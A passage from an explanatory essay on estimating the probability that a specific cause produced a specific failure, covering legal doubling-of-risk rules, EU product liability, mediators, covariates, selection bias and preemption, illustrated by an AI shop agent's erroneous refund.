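In most civil cases, claimants have to show that their account is more likely true than not. The lower bound 1 − 1/RR exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2, and American courts have adopted that threshold as a rule of thumb. One early case, Cook v. United States (1982), concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was "a greater than 50% chance" that it caused a given case, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. In 1994 the federal reference manual on scientific evidence gave judges the same threshold.

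Defence lawyers quickly adopted the manual's threshold because it also seemed to support the reverse argument, that a claimant must lose if a study found a relative risk below 2. Schachtman Law quotes a court that cited a 1995 federal appeals decision and held that, under California law, such studies must show a relative risk above 2 to be useful to a jury.

A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely. A relative risk of 1.5, for example, puts the probability of necessity between 0.33 and 1. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the threshold of 2 as a conservative reading of "more probable than not". *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point. It adds that even a relative risk above 2 is enough only if nothing distinguishes the claimant from the people in the studies, and that courts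 must still weigh the figure alongside the other evidence.

The refund shows how easily an investigator could misuse the rule. The shop's records give a relative risk of 3, well above the threshold. But after the experiment, the lower bound on the probability of causation is 0.33, so the shop can no longer say whether or not the tool was probably necessary. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8.

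### Failures that would have come later anyway

The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins object to the rule on other grounds. They distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, which the exposure helped to cause. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases, because the exposure may only have made them happen sooner. The attributable fraction includes only excess cases, so it can be much smaller than the share of cases that are etiologic.

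*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins. In each pair, one twin is exposed to a hazard and the other is not. In the first pair, the exposed twin, A, dies during the study, and the unexposed twin dies later in the study. In the second pair, both survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people died, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. But if, without the exposure, A would have lived as long as A's twin, the exposure caused A to die earlier.

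This matters in law because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would have happened later without it, or not at all. The article calls it a common fallacy to confuse the attributable fraction with the probability of causation in this sense. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 still implies a probability of causation above one half, because the excess cases are among those that courts would count as caused by the exposure. But distinguishing the two quantities makes a relative risk below 2 even weaker evidence against causation.

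For Tuesday's refund the problem is small, since the conversation lasted a few minutes and either ended in a bad refund or didn't. It would be serious for an agent that runs for weeks. Suppose an agent that manages the shop's stock database will delete something important within a month with or without a new tool, but the tool brings the deletion forward from day 25 to day 2. The monthly failure rate is the same with and without the tool, and PN for "a deletion this month" is zero. The shop would do better to ask about a deletion by day 2. However, *Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions* (Robins and Greenland, 1989) shows that the problem has no general solution. Ordinary studies can estimate the excess fraction, but estimating the etiologic fraction requires assumptions that researchers can't check against the data.

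### A presumption of causation in European law

European legislators have dealt with the gap between general and specific causation by shifting the burden of proof. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs liability for defective products, including software. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but under Article 10(3), a court presumes the link once the claimant has established that the product is defective and that the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, this means that if similar cases have shown that a type of defect typically causes a type of harm, claimants do not have to prove the link again.

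The women who sued Pfizer lost because they had little beyond that kind of evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the directive requires a proven defect, and Lipitor would not be defective merely because it raised the risk of diabetes. Still, the presumption requires less than the doubling-of-risk test, since damage can be typical of a defect even if the defect only slightly increases a risk that was already high. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, for instance with logs showing that the defective component never ran.

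Article 10(4) requires a court to presume causation if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely. Disputes about complex AI systems seem likely to fall under this rule, and the court would still have to judge how probable causation is in the single case.

Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older ones. The new rules would not help the shop recover Tuesday's money, because they compensate individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A customer whose family photos an agent deleted could rely on the new rules.

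### More than two options

Monotonicity usually no longer gives an exact answer when the cause or the outcome has more than two possible values. For example, the shop may want to compare the new tool with an older search function and with no search at all, or to distinguish a small bad refund from a large one.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, studied outcomes with ordered levels. They applied their method to data on an American job-training programme, with earnings divided into none, medium and high. Among trainees who went on to high earnings, the probability that they would have earned less without the training is between 0.17 and 0.88. If training never lowers anyone's earnings, this probability is 0.17. Even then, the probability that they would have earned nothing could be anywhere from 0 to 0.17. To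 narrow that range to a single figure, Zhang and colleagues must also assume that training raises earnings by at most one level.

Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, derived formulas for bounding these probabilities when causes and outcomes can each take many values. In one of their invented examples, patients can receive any of three treatments for high blood pressure. The share who would do well on one treatment, moderately on another and badly on the third is between 0.509 and 0.588. An earlier method gave 0.428 to 0.588, which left open whether such patients were a majority. Improvements like this are unusual. In simulations with three treatments and three outcomes, the new bounds were narrower in about 17% of cases, and the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166.

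Another example from Shu and colleagues is closer to attribution. They ask what proportion of students who passed an exam without extra help would still have passed with light or moderate help but failed with intensive help. They give a range of 0.344 to 1, but the lower bound appears to have a misplaced decimal point, because their own figures (0.0125 divided by 0.363) give 0.034. The data therefore leave the answer almost completely open.

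### How many conversations it takes

All these bounds assume that the rates are known exactly. Suppose the coin-toss experiment covered 1,000 conversations with the tool and 1,000 without it, and found 60 bad refunds with the tool and 20 without. The usual 95% interval for the relative risk runs from 1.8 to 4.9, so the lower bound on PN could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.80. The shop could not quite claim, at that level of confidence, that the tool was more likely than not to have been necessary. With only 100 conversations of each kind, and six bad refunds with the tool and two without, the interval would include a relative risk of 1, which means no average effect.

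Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculated how much data the combined bounds need. To estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05, an investigator needs at most 1,921 cases each from the experiment and the records. An earlier rule required 6,147. In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases. However, overestimates and underestimates could cancel in that average, so it is a poor guide to the error in any single estimate.

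Estimating PN takes far more data than estimating PNS when failures are rare, again because of the division by 0.03. If the shop applied the same method to its combined data, with 1,921 conversations in each sample, its lower bound of 0.33 would have a margin of error of about 0.34. To reduce the margin to 0.05, it would need roughly 88,000 conversations in each sample. Even then, PN could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 1, and the shop would need facts about Tuesday's conversation to narrow that range.

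## Which facts about the incident narrow the range?

Some of the shop's order records are ambiguous, such as those that list one purchase under two dates. Suppose one conversation in ten involves such a record. In the coin-toss experiment, 42% of those conversations ended in a bad refund with the retrieval tool and 2% without it, while in all other conversations the rate was 2% either way. The overall rates are still 6% and 2%, so a shop that doesn't know whether Tuesday's record was ambiguous still puts PN between 0.67 and 1. But if the record was ambiguous, the relative risk for Tuesday is 21 rather than 3, and the lower bound rises to 1 − 1/21, or 0.95. If the record was clear, the relative risk is 1 and the lower bound is 0.

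The upper bound is 1 in both cases. An orderly record doesn't rule out the tool as the cause, because the tool may prevent as many bad refunds as it causes.

### Facts that held beforehand

Statisticians call a fact like the state of the order record a covariate. To use one in this way, an investigator needs a fact that the candidate cause could not have influenced. Dawid and colleagues apply the basic formula to the cases that share the incident's value, s:

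max(0, 1 − 1/RR(s)) ≤ PN(s) ≤ min(1, P(no failure without the cause, given s) / P(failure with the cause, given s))

This assumes that nothing else confounds the comparison among those cases.

If the shop has lost Tuesday's record, it can average the bounds for the two kinds of record. Each kind's weight is its share of the bad refunds that occur with the tool on. Ambiguous records account for 4.2 of every 6 such refunds, or 70%, so the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0, which is 0.67 again. In general:

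Σ lower(s) × P(s, given cause and failure) ≤ PN ≤ Σ upper(s) × P(s, given cause and failure)

The shop gained nothing from this average because the tool didn't lower the failure rate for either kind of record. A covariate that nobody observed in the incident raises the lower bound only if the cause lowers the failure rate in some group. Suppose instead that the tool cuts bad refunds from 2% to 1% when the record is in order and raises them from 2% to 51% when it is ambiguous. The overall rates are still 6% with the tool and 2% without it, but ambiguous records now account for 85% of the bad refunds with the tool on. The lower bound is then 0.82, even though nobody knows whether Tuesday's record was ambiguous.

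Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018) give an extreme example in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*. Ann took a drug and died. In a trial, 30% of people died with the drug and 12% without it, so the probability that Ann would have lived without the drug (PN) is at least 0.6. But half the population has a trait, and among people who have it, 60% die with the drug and none without it. Among the rest, none die with the drug and 24% die without it. Nobody tested Ann for the trait, but she must have had it, because she died after taking the drug. PN is therefore 1, since nobody with the trait dies without the drug.

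New facts can also move the range to values that it previously excluded. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) illustrates this with a bet on a coin. Before anyone sees the coin, there is a 50% chance that a bet on heads would win and a bet on tails would lose. Once the coin shows heads, the chance is 100%. The earlier figure was still correct for a coin that nobody had seen.

### What happened in between

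Facts about events between the cause and the failure, which statisticians call mediators, are also useful. Leaving aside the ambiguous records, suppose the tool returns a stale record (an old copy of the customer's order) in one conversation in ten. The agent issues a bad refund in 42% of conversations with a stale record and 2% of those with an up-to-date one. Without the tool, the agent reads the live database and never sees a stale record. Suppose also that the tool affects refunds in no other way.

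| What the shop knows | Range for PN |
|---|---|
| Only the overall rates | 0.67 to 1 |
| How the tool causes bad refunds, but not whether Tuesday's record was stale | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Tuesday's record was stale | 0.95 to 1 |
| Tuesday's record was up to date | 0 |

The percentages are the same as for the ambiguous records, but here one fact can rule out the tool as the cause. If the record was up to date, the agent saw what it would have seen without the tool. The shop knows that 30% of the bad refunds with the tool on follow an up-to-date record. The tool caused none of those, so if the log doesn't show which record the agent saw, PN still can't exceed 0.70.

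For the general formulas, let m₁ and m₀ be the probabilities of the intermediate event with and without the candidate cause, and f₁ and f₀ the failure rates with and without the event. If the investigator knows that the event happened, PN is a product:

PN = PN(cause → event) × PN(event → failure) ≥ (1 − m₀/m₁) × (1 − f₀/f₁)

This lower bound applies when the cause makes the event more likely and the event makes the failure more likely. If the investigator knows only that such an event can occur, the lower bound stays at 1 − 1/RR. The upper bound is N / P(failure with the cause), or 1 if that is smaller, where N is the smallest of four sums:

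- m₁f₁ + m₀f₀
- m₁(1 − f₀) + m₀(1 − f₁)
- (1 − m₀)f₁ + (1 − m₁)f₀
- (1 − m₀)(1 − f₀) + (1 − m₁)(1 − f₁)

When the event and the failure are both uncommon, the first is the smallest. For the refund, it is 0.1 × 0.42 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.042. Dividing this by 0.06 gives 0.70.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, extend the product to chains of any length, provided there is no confounding at any link. They conclude that intermediate events can rule a cause out but can't prove that it was responsible, because the outcome might have happened anyway. The lower bound on PN therefore can't exceed how often the outcome is absent when the cause is absent. In one of their examples, medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Two thirds of untreated children are not healthy, so no evidence about intermediate steps can lift the lower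 bound above 0.67. This limit hardly matters for rare failures. The shop's agent avoids a bad refund in 98% of conversations without the tool, so the limit is 0.98.

How much the range narrows also depends on which step an investigator checks. In a row of 121 dominoes, for example, suppose each has a 0.995 chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.005 chance if it doesn't. If someone knocks over the first and the last falls, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461. Finding that the second domino fell raises this lower bound only to 0.463, because the second was almost certain to fall. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. Even if all of them fell, the bound is only about 0.55, since any of them could have fallen on its own. If an agent takes many similar steps and an engineer can check only one, the middle step is a good one to check.

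The assumption that the tool causes bad refunds only through stale records may be wrong, because the tool also adds text to what the model reads, and that text might distract the model even when the record is up to date. The shop can partly test the assumption by looking only at conversations with up-to-date records and comparing how often bad refunds occur with the tool on and off. If they are more common with the tool on, the tool has some other effect, and an up-to-date record no longer rules out the tool as the cause. Similar rates would support the assumption without proving it.

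Knowing about an intermediate event may not narrow the range if the cause also acts by another route. In one example, Dawid and colleagues use the intermediate event to lower the upper bound on the probability of causation from 1 to 0.81. In another, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.95, which is less useful than the 0.88 from the basic formula. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) recommends calculating both bounds and using the smaller. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (2024) divides the probability into a part for each route, for investigators who want to know which one mattered.

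### What a causal diagram adds

The shop can't tell from failure rates alone whether to treat a fact as a covariate or as an intermediate event. That depends on what affects what, which investigators can record in a causal diagram.

Mueller and colleagues show how much this can matter with an invented study of 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. Of those who took it, 68% recovered, compared with 54% of those who didn't. But the drug-takers were mostly men, who recover more often with or without the drug. Among men, 88% recovered with the drug and 98% without it. Among women, the figures were 1% and 11%. In the diagram, sex affects both whether patients take the drug and whether they recover, and nothing else confounds the two.

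If the investigators use the diagram only to correct the two overall recovery rates, the probability that the drug makes the difference for a patient (PNS) could be as high as 0.297. If they calculate the bounds separately for men and women and then average them, it is at most about 0.01. Only 2 of the 116 men who did not take the drug failed to recover. At that rate, about 6 of the 354 men who took it would have failed to recover without it. Even if the drug also caused the recovery of the one woman who recovered on it, it caused at most 7 of the 314 recoveries among patients who took it. The probability that a patient who recovered on the drug would not have recovered without it (PN) is therefore no more than about 0.02.

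Most gains are smaller. Across 100,000 randomly generated examples with a single two-valued covariate, the diagram reduced the average width of the PNS range from 0.219 to 0.166.

The method also works when causes and outcomes have more than two values. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) use a hypothetical study of a drug that might prevent diabetes. They ask what percentage of people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, but develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally and diabetes if they never took it. Taking family history into account lowers the upper bound from 55.1% to 3.3%, because in each family-history group one of those three results occurs in only one person in thirty. For intermediate events, their formulas improve only the upper bound.

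Investigators rarely know the whole causal diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a computer search for the smallest and largest probabilities that fit the data and whatever the investigator knows about the diagram. The data can come from separate studies, such as when one team at the shop has failure rates by type of order record and another has them by language, even if nobody has rates for the combinations.

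In simulations with six covariates from separate studies, the average width of the PNS range was 0.397 without covariates, 0.325 with the best single covariate and 0.317 with all six, so most of the narrowing came from one good covariate. In another simulation, using an intermediate event along with a single covariate reduced the width from 0.242 to 0.231.

Intermediate events also make the calculation harder, and Xie and Li warn that the search may stop at a local optimum, an answer that is better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall. This is a more serious problem than slow computation because if the search misses the true maximum, the upper bound will be too low and the range will look narrower than the evidence allows.

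### Fewer and fewer similar cases

Every fact that makes the reference population more like the incident also makes it smaller. If the experiment covered 1,000 conversations with the tool and 1,000 without it, about 100 in each group had ambiguous records, with 42 bad refunds among those with the tool and 2 among those without it. The 95% interval for the relative risk runs from about 5 to 84, so the lower bound on PN could be from 0.81 to 0.99. Despite the smaller sample, this range is higher and narrower than the 0.45 to 0.80 the shop got from all 2,000 conversations, because the tool has such a large effect on ambiguous records.

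Suppose the customer was also writing in Polish, which leaves five similar conversations in each group. Two of the five with the tool ended in a bad refund, and none of the five without it did. The formula now gives a lower bound of 1, but if two bad refunds fell at random among ten conversations, both would be in the group with the tool more than a fifth of the time. The shop would do better to ignore the language unless it has a reason to think language changes the tool's effect.

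Even a very large dataset can have too few cases in most groups. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data*, simulated five million experimental cases and five million observational ones. They described each case by 15 yes-or-no features, giving 32,768 possible groups, and required 1,300 cases of each kind per group. Only 529 groups had enough. They trained a neural network on 423 of those groups to predict the bounds for all the others. Its average error was 0.08 for the lower bound and 0.14 for the upper, so PN may lie outside the predicted bounds.

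Dividing the data can also inflate the lower bound when the incident's group is unknown. The formula counts the difference in groups where failures happen to be more common with the tool, but counts zero in groups where they happen to be less common. Suppose the shop split its conversations with orderly records into ten equal groups by something irrelevant, such as the last digit of the order number. The true lower bound is 0.67, but the shop would get about 0.79 on average, by chance. Cheng and colleagues show that the standard bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, fails where two terms in a bound are equal, as zero and the tool's effect are in those ten groups, so they use a different numerical method there.

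Adjusting for more facts can make an estimate less precise, even when there are plenty of cases. Suppose the night shift uses the tool more often and also gets more ambiguous records, but affects refunds in no other way. Suppose also that within each shift, tool use doesn't depend on the record. Adjusting for either the shift or the record would then remove the confounding. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, prove that if the cause never prevents the outcome, adjusting for the record alone gives the most precise estimate of PN here. In one of their simulations with 500 cases, also adjusting for the equivalent of the shift nearly doubled the variance. An investigator should therefore prefer facts that affect the failure to facts that only predict whether the candidate cause was present.

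### How the incident came to light

A missing covariate can distort the range for PN more than a missing intermediate event. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, imagine two equally common kinds of people. For one kind, exposure raises the rate of an illness from 20% to 80%, and for the other it lowers the rate from 80% to 20%. Four fifths of the exposed people belong to the first kind and four fifths of the unexposed to the second, so 68% of both groups fall ill. An analyst who ignores the two kinds sees no effect and puts PN for an exposed person who fell ill between 0 and 0.47, when the correct range is 0.71 to 1.

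In another of their examples, the correct range is 0 to 0.21. Leaving out an intermediate event widens it to 0 to 0.53, which is less precise but still contains the correct range. Leaving out the covariate instead gives 0.24 to 0.59, which doesn't overlap the correct range.

Musio and Dawid mention selection bias as another danger but calculate only the effects of confounding. For AI failures, selection may be just as important, because an investigation usually starts when somebody notices a problem. Suppose the shop's finance team notices 80% of bad refunds when the order record is clear but only 20% when it is ambiguous, because an ambiguous record makes the refund look legitimate. With the tool on, ambiguous records account for 70% of all bad refunds but only 37% of those the team notices. If Tuesday's record is lost, the lower bound on PN falls from 0.67 to 0.35, though the tool and its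 failure rates haven't changed.

If the shop knows that the record was ambiguous, the lower bound stays at 0.95, provided that nothing else about the conversation affected both the tool's effect and the chance that the team would notice the incident. Facts that explain why an incident was noticed are therefore worth recovering, even if they seem unrelated to the failure. Perhaps the team noticed Tuesday's refund because the order was unusually large. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) discusses a similar case, in which someone with an unusually severe headache can't assume that the trial's results apply. One remedy is to model statistically how severity changes the outcome. The shop would have to estimate the tool's effect on large orders from its effect on smaller ones, and the answer would depend on the model.

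Selection can also distort the failure rates, even if the shop assigned the tool by coin toss. Staff who distrust a new tool may review suspicious-looking conversations when it is on and a random sample when it is off. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) measures this distortion as the observed relative risk divided by the true one. If selection had inflated the shop's observed relative risk of 3 by a factor of 1.5, the true value would be 2 and the lower bound on PN would be 0.5. If the factor were 3, the lower bound would be 0. The shop can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of conversations with and without the tool, including those nobody complained about. That sample would also show which kinds of bad refund the finance team tends to miss.

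## What if several causes were present?

Suppose the shop recovers more of Tuesday's conversation. At step 3 the retrieval tool fetched an expired policy, and the agent issued the refund straight away. The customer was also angry, and the shop had told the agent to be generous to unhappy customers. If the tool had found nothing, the customer would have complained again at step 5, and the agent would have issued the same refund then.

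Removing only the expired policy or only the instruction to be generous would not have stopped the refund, so neither passes the but-for test. Yet the policy produced the refund and the instruction played no part. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome before another that would also have produced it. In overdetermination, two causes act together and either would have been enough, as when the agent reads the expired policy and the angry message in the same step. Again, neither cause passes the but-for test, even though the refund surely had a cause.

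The probability of necessity (PN) has the same weakness, because it is the probability that the candidate cause passes the but-for test. Someone who knew everything about Tuesday would put PN for the expired policy at zero. A low PN therefore can't rule out a candidate cause when another cause would have produced the same failure without it.

Kleinberg and Mishra describe how David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation had this problem, later proposed asking how and when the outcome would have happened, as well as whether it would. Without the policy, the refund would have come at step 5 instead of step 3, so the policy counts as a cause. Unfortunately, a slow server that delayed the refund by a second also counts as a cause.

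### Holding other facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test differently. In the version of their definition that Halpern published in 2015, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, the event and the outcome both happened. Second, changing the event while keeping some set of other facts about the case (possibly none) as they were would have prevented the outcome. Third, no part of the event would meet the second condition alone.

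In Tuesday's case, we hold fixed the fact that the agent issued no refund at step 5. If we then remove the expired policy, no refund goes out at either step, so the policy is a cause. If we remove the instruction instead, the refund still goes out at step 3, whatever else we hold fixed, so the instruction isn't a cause. In the overdetermined case, neither the policy nor the angry message passes the test alone, but the two together do, so each is part of a cause. An earlier version of the definition, from 2005, also let investigators set some facts to values they didn't actually have. Under that version, each of the two is a cause in its own right.

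To apply the definition, the shop has to write down how each event depends on the others:

- refund at step 3 = expired policy
- refund at step 5 = instruction, and no refund at step 3
- bad refund = refund at step 3, or refund at step 5

These equations simplify to "bad refund = expired policy or instruction", which is true but makes the two causes look alike. *An Algorithmic Enquiry Concerning Causality* (Kleinberg, 2010) recounts an example that Pearl used to make this point. A desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons his canteen, and the other, unaware of the poison, shoots the canteen and empties it. The traveller dies of thirst. He does die if someone poisons or shoots the canteen, but only the longer equations show that the shot kept him from drinking the poison.

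Models of causes in general usually leave such details out. Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, discuss an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a vase, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. A general model includes only the fact that the vase breaks if at least one of them throws. That is true whether Suzy throws first, Billy throws first or they throw together, so an investigator with only the general model can't tell these cases apart under any definition of causation. Under the 2005 definition, both throws are causes unless the investigator adds variables for whose stone hit the vase. Gebharter and Hüttemann find this "a bit ad hoc", because an investigator seems to need the answer before knowing which variables to add.

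That objection is weaker for software, since a log may record which step issued the refund even if no one knows why. The equation for step 5 is a bigger problem, because the agent behaves partly at random and would only have had some probability of issuing the refund there.

An investigator could instead look for a physical process that connects the cause to the effect, such as the flight of Suzy's stone. This identifies the right thrower without any counterfactuals. But suppose Billy is a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane before it can attack Suzy's bomber, and Suzy then destroys her target. No process runs from Billy's shot to the target, so by this test his shot didn't help cause the destruction, although Suzy would have failed without it. An AI agent could fail in a similar way if a search result were so long that it pushed the shop's refund rules out of the text the model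 can read. An investigator who followed only the information passing from the search result to the refund would miss the result's role in the failure.

### Two strong causes

When causes work only some of the time, investigators need to know how strong each one is. The psychologist Patricia Cheng defined the causal power of a factor as the probability that it produces the outcome independently of any other causes. If the factor never prevents the outcome and is unrelated to the other causes, then:

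power = [P(failure with the cause) − P(failure without it)] / [1 − P(failure without it)]

For the retrieval tool, power is 0.04 / 0.98, or 0.041. We divide by 0.98 because 2% of conversations would fail even without the tool, and its effect can't be seen in those. Under these assumptions, power equals the probability of sufficiency, for which the coin-toss experiment gave a lower bound of 0.041.

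Cheng and Laura Novick used powers for attribution in 2005. Suppose a candidate cause C and an alternative cause A were both present, with powers w<sub>C</sub> and w<sub>A</sub>, and the outcome E occurred. If the two act independently, Cheng and Novick's formula is:

P(C caused E) = w<sub>C</sub> / (w<sub>C</sub> + w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>C</sub> × w<sub>A</sub>)

The denominator is the probability of the outcome when both causes are present.

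Say that an expired policy has a power of 0.8 and an angry complaint, given the shop's instruction, has a power of 0.6. To keep things simple, suppose that nothing else causes bad refunds. A hundred conversations with both would divide like this:

| What was strong enough to produce a bad refund | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Both the policy and the complaint | 48 |
| Only the policy | 32 |
| Only the complaint | 12 |
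| Neither | 8 |

Ninety-two of these conversations end in a bad refund, and the policy was strong enough in 80 of them, so the formula gives 80/92, or 0.87, for the policy. For the complaint, it gives 60/92, or 0.65. These figures add up to more than 1 because the formula counts both as causes in the 48 conversations where both were strong enough.

Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), in *Time and Singular Causation*, argue that this overestimates the probability. A cause can be strong enough to produce an outcome and still not produce it, because the other cause acted first. Stephan and Waldmann had proposed a correction in 2018:

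P(C caused E) = (w<sub>C</sub> − w<sub>C</sub> × w<sub>A</sub> × α) / (w<sub>C</sub> + w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>C</sub> × w<sub>A</sub>)

Here α is the probability that A preempts C when both are strong enough.

| How often the complaint preempts the policy when both are strong enough | Calculation | Probability that the policy caused the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80/92 | 0.87 |
| Half the time | (80 − 24)/92 | 0.61 |
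| Always | (80 − 48)/92 | 0.35 |

The last figure equals PN, because the refund depended on the policy in only 32 of the 92 failures. An investigator who gives 0.35 as the probability that the policy caused the refund is assuming that the complaint always acted first. The failure rates are the same for every value of α, so no amount of data on them can show whether 0.35 or 0.87 is closer to the truth.

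Preemption matters much less when failures are rare. The tool has a power of 0.041, and the other causes, treated as a single alternative, would produce a bad refund in 2% of conversations. Both would be enough to produce one in only about eight of every 10,000 conversations. The probability that the tool caused a given bad refund is then 0.68 if the tool always acts first and 0.67 if it never does. The shop needs to worry about preemption mainly when it finds two causes in one conversation and each would probably have been enough.

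The formulas also require the causes to act independently, which the shop can check. In the earlier example, the rate of bad refunds was 6% with the tool alone and 3% with the instruction alone. If the two acted independently, the rate with both would be about 7%, but the actual rate was 10%. So the two seem to work together in some conversations, as dryness and oxygen do when a match lights, and the formulas don't apply to those conversations.

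The estimates of causal power may also be wrong. *Preemption in Singular Causation Judgments* criticises Cheng and Novick's formula for ignoring people's uncertainty about which factors are causes and how strong they are. For example, an expired policy that led to a bad refund in eight of ten test conversations may not have a power of exactly 0.8.

### Which cause acted first?

The value of α depends on when each cause began to act and how long it takes to work. Stephan and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a delay for each cause at random from its usual delays, adjust for any head start, and count how often the alternative cause takes effect first.

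In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy each hit a bottle half the time. Billy's stones usually fly faster, but Suzy throws 550 milliseconds before him. When both throws are good enough to break the bottle, Suzy's stone arrives first 20% of the time. Given that the bottle broke, the probability that Billy's stone broke it is 0.60. If they throw at the same moment, Suzy's stone arrives first 5% of the time and the probability rises to 0.65. Cheng and Novick's formula gives 0.67 in both cases.

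Stephan and colleagues also tested whether people reason like this, in four online experiments with 1,128 participants. They told participants about a kingdom with two watchtowers, which send carrier pigeons to the palace when invaders approach. The first pigeon to arrive sets off an alarm. Participants watched how quickly each tower reacted, how long its pigeons took to arrive, or both. They then learned that on a particular day both towers had sent a pigeon and the alarm had gone off, and rated how confident they were that one of the towers had caused it.

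In the first experiment every pigeon arrived, so only timing mattered. When the pigeons were equally fast, participants gave the tower that sent its pigeon earlier an average rating of 0.75 and the other tower 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. When one tower reacted sooner but had slower pigeons, they favored the tower whose pigeon would arrive first, though less strongly. In the second experiment, flight times varied from pigeon to pigeon. Average ratings were 0.91 for a tower whose pigeon would almost certainly arrive first, 0.54 when either pigeon was equally likely to, and 0.11 for a tower whose pigeon almost certainly would not.

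In the other two experiments some pigeons got lost, so strength mattered too. In the fourth, which the researchers registered in advance, the two towers in each pair were equally reliable, but one had faster pigeons. In some pairs each tower's pigeons arrived 28 times out of 30, and in others 12 times out of 30.

| Tower that participants rated | Both towers reliable | Both towers unreliable |
|---|---|---|
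| Faster pigeons | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Slower pigeons | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Participants gave the slower tower a lower rating when both towers were reliable, because the faster tower's pigeons nearly always arrive first. Cheng and Novick's formula would give both reliable towers 0.93. Correcting for preemption reduces the slower tower's score to about 0.07, so participants were correct to lower its rating but didn't lower it as much as the correction does.

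These experiments are evidence about how people judge causes, not about whether the corrected formula finds the true cause. But they suggest that an engineer can use timing sensibly after seeing how long each cause usually takes to produce its effect. Participants had learned this by watching between 10 and 30 pigeons from each tower. They also knew that there were only two possible causes and that both had been present, which the shop usually won't know.

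Nobody told them what time the alarm went off, though that might have been the most useful fact. Stephan and colleagues illustrate why timing matters with a painkiller that usually works in about 20 minutes. If the pain fades only after two hours, the drug may have failed this time, and something else may have relieved the pain.

### Checking the time window

Kleinberg and Mishra built this kind of check into their automated method for ranking causes. They first search records of many cases for general causal relationships with a time window, such as "close contact with an infected person leads to chickenpox in 10 to 21 days". A factor is a possible cause if it comes before the outcome and makes the outcome more likely.

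Some of these factors are only confounded with the outcome, like a falling barometer, which comes before rain because both follow a drop in air pressure. To weed them out, the method compares each factor C with every other possible cause X, one at a time, and averages the results:

score of C = average over all X of [P(E | C and X) − P(E | not-C and X)]

Sober's measure of strength requires every combination of the other factors, which means up to 1,024 contexts for ten other factors that are each present or absent. This score requires only ten comparisons. The method then keeps the factors whose scores stand out from the rest, assuming that most of the factors it tests have no effect.

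Kleinberg tested this stage on simulated recordings of 26 neurons, some of which made others fire. Fewer than 1% of the causes it found were false, compared with 51% for Granger causality, a method from economics that tests whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. The test was favorable because every real cause acted within 20 to 40 time units and Kleinberg had the program search only that window. The task was also to find general causes, which is easier to score than finding the cause of a single event.

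For a single event, the method checks whether each cause occurred at a time that fits its window. In Kleinberg and Mishra's example, Alice and Bob both have chickenpox. Their friend Chris has lunch with Alice on day 1, hugs Bob on day 5 and falls ill on day 14. Contact with Alice could make Chris ill between days 11 and 22, and contact with Bob between days 15 and 26. Day 14 is too early for Bob to be the cause, so Alice is the only candidate. If Chris had fallen ill on day 16, both contacts would have fitted, and the method would have ranked them by their scores.

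When investigators don't know whether a cause occurred, Kleinberg and Mishra weight its score by the probability that it did:

support = score × P(the cause occurred at a time that fits, given the known facts)

They estimate this probability from past records that match the known facts. With the earlier scores of 0.07 for the tool and 0.04 for the instruction, the tool ranks first if both were in force. But if the log entry for the tool is missing and the other evidence gives a 50% chance that it was on, its support falls to 0.035 and the instruction ranks first. Kleinberg (2012), in *Token Causality*, suggests using the method in intensive care, where doctors have more information than they can easily take in and must still work out which symptoms are side effects of an underlying illness.

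The program checks the strongest general causes first, and checks weaker ones only if none of the strong ones occurred or their support is very low. This saves time, but it can give the wrong answer when an unusual cause and a common one are both present.

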